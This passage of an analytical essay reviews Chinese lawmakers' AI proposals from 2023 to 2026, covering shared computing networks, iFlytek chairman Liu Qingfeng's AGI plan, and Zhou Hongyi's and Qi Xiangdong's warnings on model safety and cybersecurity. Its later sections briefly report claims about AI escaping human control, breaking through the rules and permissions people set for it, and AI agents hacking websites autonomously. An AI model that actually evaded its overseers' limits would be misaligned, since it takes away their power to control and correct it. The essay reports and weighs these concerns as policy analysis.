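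Kimi K3 also supports part of Zhang's argument. On 19 July, Moonshot stopped accepting new paid subscriptions because demand had nearly exhausted its computing power. Zhu Guowei and Jiang Baozheng (2026), in *仅靠模型突破成就不了AI大产业*, accept that the company may have misjudged demand, but they also blame the limited supply of advanced chips and the poor sharing of computing power between regions and owners. The shortage was in inference, which means running a finished model for its users. China Daily's *Framework for AI expansion mooted* (2026) reports that Zhou Hongyi had made inference a focus of his March 2026 proposal. Scattered centres can handle inference much more easily than training, because they can process separate users' requests independently. Moonshot's shortage is therefore a better argument for letting companies share spare capacity than for having one national team do the training.

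The state had already tried pooling resources for training. The governments of Guangdong and Shenzhen founded Peng Cheng Laboratory in 2018, and its equipment helped Huawei develop the PanGu models, according to MERICS. The laboratory also built an open model of its own. Such state support can produce large models, but private companies made the ones that attracted most attention in 2025 and 2026.

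### Cao Peng and the case for using Chinese chips

Cao Peng, a CPPCC member who heads the cloud unit of the online retailer JD.com, agreed with Zhang in 2024 that China needed its own chips, but he proposed a different way to improve them. He thought the most important thing was "to start using them". Widespread use shows chip makers what to fix, and better chips then attract more users. He wanted the government to encourage companies to use Chinese AI chips together with Chinese software for scheduling work across them.

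Cao offered JD.com as an example to follow. The company said 90 percent of its applications could run stably on domestic infrastructure, and that its retail, logistics and financial services used tens of thousands of domestic processor cores. Those figures are weak evidence about AI training, since a processor that handles orders and payments well may be useless for it. JD.com's cloud business could also profit from a policy that steered customers towards systems it had already adapted.

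Zhang would have the national team choose the best technical route, while Cao's method needs many customers to try many chips. The market in 2026 looked more like Cao's version. Yang (2026) reports in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* that nearly every computing supplier at that July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai showed a "supernode", a group of chips linked so closely that they work as one computer. Huawei's joined 1,024 chips. Sugon exhibited an all-Chinese cluster of 100,000 chips, ten times the number in the centre Zhang had cited sixteen months earlier, though an exhibit does not show how well a cluster trains a model. An executive at the chip maker Moore Threads told Yang that computing power was still in short supply.

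### Kou Gang's network and the state's

Kou Gang, a professor at the Southwestern University of Finance and Economics, proposed pooling computing power in March 2023, a year before Zhang. According to a press summary translated by ChinaTalk, Kou said that China had plenty of computing infrastructure, but some regions were busy while others had spare capacity. He also said that supercomputing centres had different rules and login systems, and that small companies could not afford enough computing time.

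He wanted dedicated lines to connect the centres into one network, which would send each job to a centre with spare capacity. Users would log in once and pay for what they used. Kou's network would serve many developers, whereas Zhang wanted to concentrate resources on a few. They also disagreed about the problem. Kou complained that large-model development had become a contest among a select few institutions, and he wanted new companies to break up monopolies.

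The government had begun work on such a network before either of them spoke, so Kou was asking it to extend and improve an existing project. In May 2021, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's chief economic planning agency, and three other bodies issued a plan for national computing hubs, according to Huanqiu's *“东数”真正“西算”还要过几关* (2023). A further notice followed in February 2022. In June 2022, nine months before Kou's proposal, Peng Cheng Laboratory's China Computing Net went online. Gao Wen, the laboratory's director, expected people to buy computing power like electricity, without caring where it came from.

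Two national plans came out between Kou's proposal and Zhang's. The industry ministry (MIIT) and other bodies issued the first, the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, in October 2023, with yearly targets up to 2025. Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) reports that five authorities followed in December with a plan for a preliminary national system by the end of 2025. The government had therefore just renewed "East Data, West Computing" when Zhang criticized it in March 2024.

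The closest official match to Kou's request is the Computing Power Interconnection Action Plan, which was circulating by June 2025. It calls for common standards and national, regional and industry platforms by 2026, and for standardised connections among public computing resources nationwide by 2028. The plan appeared two years after Kou's proposal, but it cites the two 2023 plans as its basis.

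In April 2026, a top-level decision made the computing network one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside those for water and electricity. Two months later, the NDRC said that market forces would play the decisive role in building it, according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). This approach is quite different from a national team formed by the state. In September, the industry ministry announced that it could monitor computing power nationwide, China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports, though monitoring capacity is easier than moving computing jobs across the network. In October, central guidelines again listed the network as a priority, according to Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026).

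A national service platform now connects computing platforms in 31 provincial-level regions. Its marketplace offers over 300 large models and has more than 10,000 business users, much as Kou had hoped.

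## Liu Qingfeng, 2024: a national development plan for AGI

Delegates wanted the state to relieve shortages of training data as well as computing power. In March 2023 Liu Qingfeng, the chairman of iFlytek, asked for a public supply of training data, and a year later he included requests for both in a much larger proposal, a national development plan for AGI. This is the easiest of the AGI proposals to compare with later policy, because it contained nine measures, some of them quite specific, and the government has since published two long documents on the same topics.

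### The 2023 request

*NPC deputy calls for more efforts toward China's large language models* (Ma, 2023) reports that Liu began from the "significant gap" he saw between ChatGPT and the models Chinese companies and institutes had released by then. He wanted leading companies to head the effort to close this gap, working with universities.

South China Morning Post's *China is playing catch-up in a ChatGPT world, Chinese lawmaker says* reports that Liu asked for state-level special projects to support this work over the long term and bring in the new national laboratories. He said China also had to strengthen its computing power, data storage and operating systems, and depend less on foreign ones. He pointed out that ChatGPT's developers had drawn on the internet and on electronic books from American public libraries, and said China should set up a national platform to gather material of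 similar quality and share it with developers. In the meantime, he suggested, China could try out large models in schools, hospitals and the legal system.

He also wanted research on the disruption AI might cause, including job losses, and on how the government could guide the transition.

In these accounts Liu spoke of "cognitive intelligence" large models, not AGI. Two months later iFlytek released one called Spark, whose Chinese name includes the word "cognitive."

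### A successor to the 2017 plan

By March 2024 Liu was calling the same technology AGI and wanted a national plan for it, modelled on the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan that the State Council issued in July 2017. *Full Translation* (2017), from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, calls the 2017 plan "seminal". According to MacroPolo's *ChinAI Archive*, the plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set targets for the core AI industry's output of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and more than a trillion by 2030.

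Ministries and provinces can base their own plans on a national one. Within five months of the State Council's earlier plan, the industry ministry had written a three-year action plan for breakthroughs in particular products and better sensors and chips. The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) names iFlytek among the prominent companies in that drive, so Liu had seen first-hand what a State Council plan could do for an industry.

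Liu told China Daily that China had built up technology and research teams since 2017, but that generative AI had intensified the competition and left China behind the United States in key respects. The new plan would build on the old one and fix the weaknesses. It would cover computing power, data, evaluation standards, early-stage research, talent, law, and ethics.

There are two main accounts of the proposal. Global Times' *China ought to formulate AGI development plan* (2024) relies on a document that iFlytek sent to the newspaper on 5 March. China Trade News (2024), which heard from Liu the same day, gives much more detail. Global Times calls the proposal a motion, but it was more likely a suggestion, because Liu was asking the government for a plan rather than asking the legislature for a law.

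### The nine measures

China Trade News sets out five measures at length and lists four more in a closing sentence.

1. The state would run special projects for five years to support research on general-purpose base models, covering computing power, data and algorithms. Local governments that could afford it would issue special bonds to build computing centres. State-owned companies would give preference to Chinese models, and sensitive or strategic fields would use only models under Chinese control. Another special project would develop multilingual models for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure and trade programme.
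2. Chinese models would become the centre of an industrial ecosystem, with an open-source community, access for outside developers, and uses in factories, cars, household appliances and service robots.
3. A national platform would collect training data, including public records, electronic books, audio, video and industry data. National laboratories and leading companies, among others, would compete for set tasks and get early, cheap access.
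4. National institutions and leading companies would publish standards for testing models and hold regular evaluations, so that buyers did not have to trust commercial rankings or scores that developers had gamed.
5. Researchers would study how new abilities emerge in large models, how to make training and inference trustworthy, and how models can learn by themselves. They would also work with brain scientists and quantum physicists and apply AI to other sciences.
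6. Large models would enter every stage of schooling, and universities would find new ways to train the most gifted AI students.
7. The state would study what skills people need in an age of AGI and train more people to apply it.
8. Lawmakers would speed up the drafting and deliberation of laws on AGI.
9. The state would fund policy research on the ethics of AGI and its human side.

Neither account gives a budget or a lead ministry. The first measure would clearly cost the most, and Liu put it first because he regarded base models as the "main battlefield" of competition with the United States. Yu found that most delegates that year, unlike Liu, saw AGI as a distant goal and thought China's advantage was in applications. Zhou Hongyi, for example, thought China needed more time to catch up in base models but could find its own path in applications straight away. Liu wanted China to compete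 in both, with the state paying for base models.

Liu used "AGI" in a weaker sense than Zhu Songchun did. He measured progress against OpenAI's models, and his research programme was mostly about large models.

Liu's data platform would have admitted established institutions and leading companies first, leaving small developers to wait. Kou Gang, by contrast, had wanted shared computing power to help new companies break up monopolies.

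### Law and ethics

The last two of the nine measures concern law and ethics. China Trade News gives each a single clause, while the first five get a paragraph or more. The reporter may have shortened the last two, but the other accounts also give them little prominence. China Daily lists law and ethics last, and Global Times, working from the company's own document, mentions neither.

One research topic in the fifth measure, trustworthy training and inference, could include some safety work, but the proposal otherwise contains little about safety. China Trade News' account of it does not use the word *anquan* ("safety" or "security") or mention accidents, misuse or loss of control. The account uses the phrase *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable", six times, but the phrase is easy to misread in translation. Liu was worried that a foreign government could cut off China's chips or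 software, and a system is "controllable" in this sense if Chinese suppliers provide it, whether or not people can control what it does.

A law on AGI could of course have dealt with safety. Liu did not tell either newspaper what he wanted in one.

### How far behind was China?

Liu made his case with a forecast, which Yu translates from an interview in China Economic News. He estimated that Spark could reach GPT-4's best current level within six months, but that the gap might grow to more than a year once OpenAI released GPT-5. China could then close it in one to two years if it organised its computing power, data and training well, which was roughly what his plan proposed.

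By iFlytek's own measure, Liu met the first deadline early. On 27 June 2024, less than four months after the session, the company launched Spark 4.0, which he presented as a match for GPT-4 Turbo in every respect. China Electronics News reports that at the launch he repeated his warning that GPT-5, a larger model trained for longer on more data, could put China more than a year behind again. GPT-4 was by then fifteen months old, so matching it did not mean iFlytek had caught up with OpenAI.

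The second half of the forecast was less accurate. GPT-5 did not come out until August 2025, and by then DeepSeek had shown with R1 that a Chinese company could come close to the best American models. Gao Wen of Peng Cheng Laboratory, also an NPC deputy, still thought in March 2026 that the United States had deeper foundations in base models and theory, while China was better at applications and engineering. By late 2026 the best Chinese open models were some months behind the leading American ones. Liu was right that a gap would remain, but it seems to have been smaller than he feared, and China narrowed it without a national AGI plan.

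Spark was also not the model that most visibly narrowed the gap. Liu's forecast treated iFlytek's progress as a fair guide to China's, which is understandable for the company's chairman but a weak basis for a national estimate. His evidence for Spark's quality was sometimes thin too. In October 2023, five months before he asked the state to protect the market from rankings without authority, he announced that Spark 3.0 was stronger overall than ChatGPT, citing a report by the Guoyan Institute of Economic Research. The institute has links to a State Council research centre, according to China Daily's *iFlytek unveils latest version of its large language model* (2023), but its name suggests expertise in economics rather than software testing.

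### What iFlytek stood to gain

iFlytek is partly state-owned, and the United States has sanctioned it over its role in surveillance in Xinjiang. The US Commerce Department put it on the entity list in October 2019, three years before the general controls on advanced chips. The company therefore had to look for Chinese hardware earlier than most of its rivals did.

At a business forum in August 2023, Liu said that China had no problem with algorithms but that Nvidia had always held back the country's computing power. He then said that Huawei's chips had caught up with Nvidia's A100, according to Pandaily's *Large-scale Models Will Benchmark Against GPT-4 in the Next Year* (2023). The A100 was three years old by then, and Nvidia was already selling its successor. About a month before the 2024 session, iFlytek released Spark 3.5 (China Daily, 2024), which it said it had trained entirely on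 domestic computing power.

If sensitive fields may use only models under Chinese control, which models qualify depends on how strictly officials define control. Any Chinese company's model would meet a loose definition, but a strict one would also require the training chips to be Chinese, which would have left iFlytek with very few competitors.

The other measures also suited iFlytek. By the end of 2023, 27,000 developers had built 49,000 applications on Spark, so support for developers using Chinese models would have helped an existing business. The company ran seven data centres in four cities, according to China Daily (2023). It sold AI to schools, hospitals and the legal profession, and since October 2023 it had been releasing specialised models with large companies in twelve industries. Multilingual models for the Belt and Road were a natural extension for a speech-recognition company.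 A leading company that helped to write the official tests would also have some influence over how its own products scored.

None of this makes the proposal wrong. American export controls were real, and iFlytek had trained a large model without Nvidia's chips, so it knew better than most what was missing. But none of the first seven measures seems likely to have disadvantaged the company.

### Chips in 2025, health assistants in 2026

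The connection between Liu's advice and his company's position became clearer at the 2025 session. *LLMs using domestic chips need of hour* (Ma, 2025) reports that he asked for special funding for companies that develop Chinese AI chips and for companies that train large models on them. He also proposed that state-owned companies give priority to models developed on Chinese chips, now making the strict definition of control explicit.

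According to Liu, every publicly downloadable large model except Spark had been trained on Nvidia's chips. If he was right, such a purchasing rule would at first have mainly favoured Spark's supplier. It would also have counted against DeepSeek, which had just had success with R1.

Liu's technical argument was stronger than this suggests. Chinese chips lacked good supporting software, such as open-source training frameworks and development platforms, and companies had little reason to write it while their models ran on Nvidia's chips. He said relying on foreign chips was like "building a skyscraper on someone else's foundation". Cao Peng had made much the same argument the year before, saying that chips improve when people use them. Liu wanted the state to pay the early users. He also wanted wider use of AI in industry, where each application would produce data to improve the next model.

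He made a separate proposal that year on hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact.

In 2026, Liu asked the government to include AI services in basic public healthcare, start a national project on AI for rare diseases, and teach people to work with AI from school through adult education. For people who run "one-person companies" with the help of AI, he proposed simpler registration, suitable tax rules, easier credit, and subsidies for computing and software. *AI将成为全民智能助手* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), the China Securities Journal interview that reports these proposals, includes no call for an AGI plan.

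The health proposal contained the most concrete safety measure in any of these requests. An AI family doctor or health assistant would have to meet standards for data security and accuracy before it went into use. Officials would then keep monitoring its results, and rules would set out where it could be used and who was responsible. This is ordinary product regulation, like the rules for medicines and medical devices, and has little to do with AGI. It would also have reassured public buyers of the health assistants Liu wanted the state to provide.

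### Did China issue an AGI plan?

China has not published a national development plan for AGI, but in the following two years it produced two documents that cover most of Liu's seven areas.

The first came from the State Council, the body that issued the 2017 plan. Its opinions on the AI+ initiative, dated 21 August 2025, are available in English as *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (State Council, 2025). "Opinions" are a standard form of policy guidance to ministries and provinces. These mainly cover the use of AI in science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, regards these figures as signals to officials and companies about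 where to focus, rather than as real targets. Eight further items cover what AI development requires, and these are the ones to compare with Liu's list.

The second document is the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030 and was approved by the NPC in March 2026. The Chinese text (National People's Congress, *China 15th Five Year Plan*, 2026) has three chapters on AI, covering computing, algorithms and data; the use of AI; and its regulation. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan.

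| Liu's 2024 measure | AI+ opinions, August 2025 | 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Five-year special projects for base models | Research on basic theory and model architecture; more public funding; no special project | Research on theory, core technology and model architecture; possible very large computing clusters; no special project |
| 2. Ecosystem under Chinese control | Support for AI chips, their software and open-source communities | "Independent and controllable" hardware and software; closer coordination of models, chips, cloud services and applications |
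| 3. National platform for training data | High-quality datasets; copyright rules suited to AI; release of publicly funded content | National data system; collections of training text; datasets for six named sectors; rules on fair use of training data |
| 4. Official tests of models | Better systems for assessing models' abilities | Better systems for assessing models' abilities |
| 5. Early-stage research | AI for science; joint work with quantum technology and other fields | AI for science; joint work with quantum technology and life sciences; brain-inspired systems |
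| 6 and 7. Education and talent | AI education at every level; "unconventional" ways to train leading talent | Rapid expansion of AI degree courses; AI in teaching; digital skills for everyone |
| 8. Laws | Better AI laws and further legislative work | Better AI laws; rules on rights to AI output and on the duties of developers and users |
| 9. Research on ethics | Research on how AI affects human judgement and ethical norms | Ethical guidelines |
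| A plan for AGI | AGI not named | AGI named in one clause |

Liu's proposal and the government's policy cover almost all the same subjects. This is weak evidence that the government adopted his ideas, since any national AI policy drawn up in 2025 would have included computing power, data, talent and law. A better test is whether the government took up the details particular to Liu, and the results are mixed.

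Neither document's AI provisions include the five-year special projects for base models or a leading role for companies in official testing. Policy moved in almost the opposite direction from the proposal for local bonds to fund computing centres. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in DigiChina's forum that local governments had rushed to build data centres without enough regard for power supply or demand, and that the Five-Year Plan reasserts central control over where they are built. The plan favours computing centres that the market builds and runs, with the government as a customer.

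Government policy has matched his preference for Chinese technology more closely, though mostly outside the two texts. Charles Sun of Yale writes in the same forum that the finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and that some data centres with Chinese chips have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half. He adds that working on Chinese hardware has in effect become a condition for large public contracts. This is close to what Liu requested in 2025. China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the head of the agency that supervises central state-owned companies told them to provide computing infrastructure and spread the use of AI. But American export controls gave the government ample reason to favour Chinese chips even without advice from iFlytek.

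Leading companies also got some of what Liu had sought for them in 2023. The Five-Year Plan promises them more say over technical routes and spending in state research projects, and better access to national scientific data. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University points out in the forum that the previous plan had already called for companies to lead innovation, so the government was repeating an aim it had not achieved. Liu had also worried about jobs, and in the AI+ opinions the State Council wants officials to use AI to assess risks to employment and to steer resources towards fields that create work.

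On risk, both documents go well beyond Liu's 2024 proposal and its section on law and ethics. The State Council lists opaque models, hallucinations and biased algorithms among the dangers to prevent, and promises monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Five-Year Plan adds risk management throughout an AI system's life, security assessments and the registration of algorithms.

### Twelve characters in the Five-Year Plan

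The Five-Year Plan's twelve-character clause on AGI reads 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for AGI". It ends a sentence that encourages work on multimodal models, AI agents, robots and groups of cooperating machines. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the Five-Year Plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. That is true only if one excludes the 2017 plan, which included a research topic on general AI.

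Readers disagree about what the clause means. Johanna Costigan, an editor of DigiChina's forum, translates the term as "general-purpose AI" and contrasts it with American definitions based on human-like intelligence. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *china declares agi development to be a part of 5 year plan* also prefers "general-purpose", and adds that even the English phrase "artificial general intelligence" does not imply a machine that outperforms people at everything. The plan's next sentence supports this translation, because it uses the same adjective, *tongyong*, for the general-purpose large models that Chinese companies already sell.

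The verb "explore" suggests otherwise, because China already had hundreds of general-purpose models by 2026 and it would make little sense to explore paths to something it had. Costigan herself reads "paths" as a sign of a longer-term goal, and notes that AGI was missing from that year's Government Work Report. The term most likely means a system more general than today's, with no commitment on how general it must be. A separate passage on brain science promises a "brain-inspired general intelligent system", which is closer to Zhu's approach than to Liu's.

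According to another comment in the LessWrong discussion, a Five-Year Plan matters more than the 2017 plan did because its priorities usually influence officials' promotion criteria. That may well be true of the targets for AI in industry, but the plan sets no date, budget or measure of success for AGI, so there is nothing to judge officials on.

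## Zhou Hongyi and Qi Xiangdong, 2023–2026: model safety and cybersecurity

Liu Qingfeng's 2024 plan for AGI contained very little about safety, but at the same session two cybersecurity executives, Zhou Hongyi of Qihoo 360 and Qi Xiangdong of Qi An Xin, filed proposals about the dangers of large models. Qi also helped found Qihoo 360 (China Daily, *AI pioneer proposes enhanced data security measures*, 2025), and Qi An Xin later split off from it. Both men know a great deal about how attackers break into computers, and their companies sell protection against the dangers they describe.

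The full texts of Zhou's and Qi's proposals are not public, so most of what follows comes from interviews. For 2024, this section also draws on a press summary of Zhou's proposal, which Yu translates, and a short account of Qi's in his own company's magazine.

### Zhou in 2023: research institutes paired with industry

For five years Zhou's proposals had mostly concerned cybersecurity and current topics in the technology industry, and in early 2023 that topic was ChatGPT. He told Peng (2023), in *AI大模型技术攻关需产研协同创新*, that OpenAI had concentrated on research while Microsoft contributed engineering and product sense. He called for a Chinese "Microsoft + OpenAI" that would divide the work the same way and use feedback from users to improve the model. He also wanted the state to support several long-term, national open-source projects for large models, so that developers outside the partnership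 could contribute.

His AI proposal, as reported, made no request on safety. A separate proposal covered security in cities, which he said bought security equipment and then could not afford to run it. He wanted each city to pool its data, experts and analysis in a digital security service centre, and local governments to include these centres in their development plans. 360 had already built such centres. A third proposal promoted online software for small businesses, another 360 product.

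Zhou was much more dramatic outside the session. Shi (2023), in *ChatGPT Could Threaten Mankind in Two or Three Years*, reports that he predicted the chatbot would probably develop a self-awareness that threatened the human race, because a system with hundreds of billions of parameters would gain abilities its designers could not foresee. Five weeks later, Elon Musk and a group of AI experts called for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4. Liu (2023), in *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks*, reports that Zhou rejected the idea on the social network Weibo, writing that failing to develop such models was the biggest security risk. He added that it was too early to worry because Chinese companies were two years behind GPT-4.

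These statements are hard to reconcile. If ChatGPT might threaten humanity within three years, China being two years behind would not reduce the danger, since it would come from the American model. He was consistent only in wanting China to build its own model. The day before the Weibo post, he had shown an audience a prototype of 360's chatbot. It often gave wrong answers, but 360's shares briefly rose by the daily limit of 10 percent before closing 2.4 percent higher, as Yicai Global's *Chinese Cybersecurity Giant 360 Jumps After Founder Showcases Its Self-Developed ChatGPT-Like Bot* (2023) reports.

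Shen, in *Chinese tech entrepreneur says large language models should be 'kept in a cage'*, reports that in July 2023 he gave government bodies and companies the more modest advice to keep the models separate from their existing systems and use them as a "co-pilot". He said a model built deeply into a company's operations from the start "could be hard to restrain". This is a worry about control, but an IT manager might have the same worry about any unreliable software.

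### Technical, content and human security, 2024

At the next session, Zhou made a proposal about the dangers of large models. He sorted these dangers into three categories, which Yu translates as technical security, content security and human security. Technical security covers faults in the models and the systems around them, including their networks, data and output. Content security covers people's misuse of models. Human security covers the "powerful capabilities" of strong AI and whether they can be controlled.

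Zhou asked the government for security standards for large models and for evaluations to stop people from misusing or exploiting them, according to China Daily's *CPPCC member urges focus on AI security* (2024). He also argued that developers should build security into a model from the start, because adding a separate module afterwards no longer worked. He wanted government bodies and state-owned companies to work with firms that had both AI and security skills. His own company, 360, was such a firm, and Yu calls this request perhaps self-serving.

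Zhou also argued for speed alongside these warnings. He called the development of general models a contest of national destiny, and pointed out that OpenAI had dropped its ban on military use as its cooperation with the US Department of Defense grew. According to 360's own digest of his interviews, another reason to attend to model safety is that China might otherwise face restrictions in future international competition. A second proposal that year urged companies to adapt large models to particular industries.

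### Was "human security" about existential risk?

Yu introduces Zhou's categories as a warning that AI could pose an existential threat to humanity. The translated summary mentions strong AI and doubts about controlling it, but not extinction or a machine takeover.

Zhou was probably thinking of larger risks than leaks and fake videos. "Strong AI" usually means a machine with general intelligence, and the AI security report that Qi An Xin (2024) published during the same session defines it as a system that can understand, learn and carry out any intelligent task. Zhou also connected "controllable" with the system's abilities, whereas Liu used the word to mean that Chinese suppliers provide the technology. A year earlier, Zhou had said that ChatGPT might threaten the human race.

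He made little use of the idea, which is evidence for the other side. In his interview with China Daily, the third category appears as "ethics", and his examples are fraud with deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) and attacks on a country's political and national security. Two days later, the same newspaper's *Biz leaders offer thoughts on China's future at two sessions* (2024) called it "human security" and connected the risks with recent breakthroughs in AGI. His main remedies targeted misuse and would not help much if a system escaped the control of well-meaning owners. Evaluations could in principle test for that, but the accounts do not mention such tests. When China Daily (2024) asked him about AI and cybersecurity at the end of July 2024, he named only two major challenges, flaws in the models and criminals who use them.

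Yu's reading is therefore only partly justified. Zhou did raise the possibility that people might fail to control a very capable AI, which neither Zhu Songchun nor Liu Qingfeng did in the press accounts of their proposals. But "existential" is Yu's word, and none of the requests in Zhou's proposal depends on believing that AI could cause human extinction.

### Qi's novice hackers

Qi warned mainly that AI could increase the number of attackers, which the need for expertise had previously limited. In March 2023 he said that ChatGPT could learn professional knowledge quickly and raise the skill of hackers, so that "even ordinary people who don't understand code can become hackers", in ChinaTalk's translation.

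He gave this warning in interviews. None of his five proposals that year had AI in its title. Three were about private companies, and the other two were about data security and a target of "zero accidents" in cybersecurity.

The evidence that AI helped novices hack was mixed at the time. Qi An Xin's 2024 report describes criminal chatbots such as WormGPT, which cost 100 euros a month and supposedly wrote malicious code and phishing emails. It adds that nobody could yet judge how well they worked, and that some might be scams aimed at other criminals. The report also cites stronger evidence from a February 2024 study at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Researchers there built agents by giving language models tools for browsing the web and calling other software, and the agents broke into vulnerable websites without human guidance. The agents did not need to know the weakness in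 advance, so an attacker using one would need very little skill.

Qi An Xin expected agents to make fully automated attacks practical within one or two years. This was a good forecast. By 2026, AI systems could find software flaws faster than human experts and could find flaws the experts had missed.

Other parts of the report are less careful. It puts the Pentagon's planned increase in spending on AI-related cybersecurity in 2024 at about $245.7 billion, which would be more than a quarter of the US defence budget. The same magazine gives the cybersecurity budget of all American civilian agencies as $13 billion. The report also gives no source for its claim that deepfake fraud rose by 3,000 percent in 2023.

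Qi also changed his mind about the remedy. In 2023 he preferred "human + machine" to defeating AI with AI, because he saw cybersecurity as fundamentally a contest between people. In March 2026 he told China Electronics News that using AI against AI was one of three keys to balancing innovation and security, along with protection throughout a system's life and clear rules on permissions and content. The change was reasonable because attacks had become much faster, but his company had also spent the intervening years adding AI to its products.

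In the 2026 interview he called for "safety guardrails" for AI, with robots as his main example. He said an attacker could poison the data a robot uses to make decisions, break in through its software or cloud connection, or hijack its signal from nearby. He also mentioned hallucinations, but most of the dangers he listed involve a person taking control of the machine. Guardrails against intruders would not solve the problem of a robot that escaped all human control.

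### Subsidies like those for electric cars

Qi's 2024 proposal was called "Innovate and develop 'AI + security' to safeguard Chinese modernisation". He asked the state to support joint research on AI for cybersecurity, train more specialists and encourage industries to use the new products. He used electric cars as the model for the last measure. Companies that developed "AI + security" products would receive government funds, cheap loans or help with research costs.

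There is a respectable economic argument for public money here. A company with poor security harms others as well as itself, and because it bears only part of the losses from a break-in, it tends to buy too little protection. Qi An Xin's magazine describes a supermarket chain in Nanchang that let viruses infect its servers, which hackers then used to attack other networks. The local internet regulator fined the chain 50,000 yuan, but the victims had no say in how much it spent on security.

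That argument supports subsidies for buyers such as the supermarket, or larger fines. Qi filed his request under "demand", but in Yu's account the money would go to companies that develop the products. The comparison with cars is also weaker than it looks, because a driver soon finds out whether an electric car works, while a company that has had no breach cannot easily tell whether its security software is good or nobody has tried to break in. If the state pays for novelty, it may fund many products labeled "AI" that prevent few attacks.

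Qi believed that China spent too little on cybersecurity in general. In 2023 he told the China Securities Journal that cybersecurity made up 16.57 percent of the IT budgets of non-defence agencies in the US government, against about 3 percent in China. The newspaper does not explain which Chinese budgets his figure covers, though the gap may be real. His company had just become profitable, earning 55 million yuan in 2022 on revenue of 6.63 billion. In 2023 he also asked for an accounting rule that would let companies spread the cost of strategic research over several years, so that the research would not reduce their profits while it was under way.

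### The dispute over hallucinations, 2025

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 changed the mood of the industry, and in March Zhou asked the government for leniency. China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025) reports that he wanted flexible regulation that would "moderately tolerate" hallucinations and give companies the chance to correct ordinary mistakes themselves. He argued that pressure for accuracy makes a model less creative, and that companies afraid of punishment would not take the risks that had produced DeepSeek.

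Liu Qingfeng took nearly the opposite view at the same session. According to Chinese press coverage of his proposal, he worried that false text from models would spread across the internet and contaminate the information that people and later models rely on. He wanted a system of labels for trustworthy data, and technology to detect false material and regularly remove it.

The two proposals conflict less than the headlines suggested, because Zhou was writing about how regulators treat companies and Liu about what happens to the public's information. A regulator could let a company fix a chatbot's mistake without a fine and still require labels on reliable data. The proposals do conflict over how accurate a model must be before release. The sensible standard depends on the use, since invented details are welcome in a short story but an invented dose in a prescription could kill someone. Zhou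 limited his request to "general mistakes", which leaves room for stricter rules in medicine, and a year later Liu asked for accuracy standards for AI health assistants.

Each position also suited its author's company. 360 was selling general AI products to the public, and its first chatbot had made many mistakes. iFlytek's customers, such as hospitals, pay for accuracy.

Zhou continued to raise security while asking for tolerance. He told the state broadcaster CGTN that DeepSeek's growing popularity called for attention to AI security, and that he had suggested the country use a security model to prevent risks, according to CEOInterviews' *Zhou Hongyi on AI safety*. 360 makes such models. Ouyang (2025), in *AI advance prompting security safeguards*, reports that Qi warned during the session that AI was making cyberattacks more sophisticated and harder to detect. Qi also wanted local governments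 to keep supporting private technology companies.

### Agents, inference and security, 2026

By March 2026 Zhou thought Chinese models were good enough and that the next task was to put agents into use. An agent uses a large model to reason and acts by itself. If a user wants coffee, a chatbot suggests opening a delivery app, while an agent opens the app, chooses the drink and pays. Zhou described the economy of agents as a chain of "six forces": electricity, computing power, intelligence, talent, security and productivity.

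One of his three groups of requests concerned computing power for inference, which agents need in large amounts. Lv and Zhu report in *Chinese Tech Execs Propose Policies to Promote AI Use, Inference Computing Power* that he wanted clusters of fast inference chips near industrial areas and support for Chinese designs, within the national computing network that Kou Gang had wanted to extend. He also asked for public platforms where small companies could build agents cheaply.

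The third group was about security. Huanqiu reports that he wanted the government to support companies with both AI and security skills in making "security agents", which would find and fix software flaws and trace attacks. Under his proposal, the state would deploy them in bulk in critical infrastructure and put proven ones on a list for priority purchasing. He summed this up in the slogan "use models to govern models".

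Zhou explained the thinking to Ma Jun of Global Times. He said "hacker agents" never sleep and can copy themselves as long as they have computing power, so a human defender is badly outnumbered. AI also has its own problems, including the alignment of its values. An agent with bad values might do harm through a car, robot or drone, whereas a chatbot would write something objectionable. He expected people to stop managing computer code altogether, because AI would write far more of it than they could check, and only other AI systems could search it for flaws.

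Zhou hoped this would end the defenders' old disadvantage. Security companies had always assumed that large programs contain flaws nobody can fully remove. If AI found and removed half of them, he argued, hackers might not be able to find the rest either.

Zhou's hope that attackers will be left with nothing depends partly on whether their AI finds the same flaws as the defender's. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the defender's AI finds 50, which the company repairs. The attacker's AI can also find half of the original 100. If it can find only the same 50, the attacker is left with nothing. If the two systems search in unrelated ways, the attacker can still expect to find 25 of the remaining 50, and one may be enough to get in. Defenders would do better if they ran several different systems or searched before the attacker did, but only if somebody repaired the flaws they found.

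### "Certain" loss of control

Zhou's language became much stronger in September 2026, when he told a public security forum that AI was dealing three blows to traditional cybersecurity. He said AI could find flaws better than people, could use them to attack automatically, and would break through the rules, permissions and boundaries people set for it. Caijing's *周鸿祎亮相全球公共安全合作论坛* (2026), which reports the speech, carries a notice that the text is company publicity.

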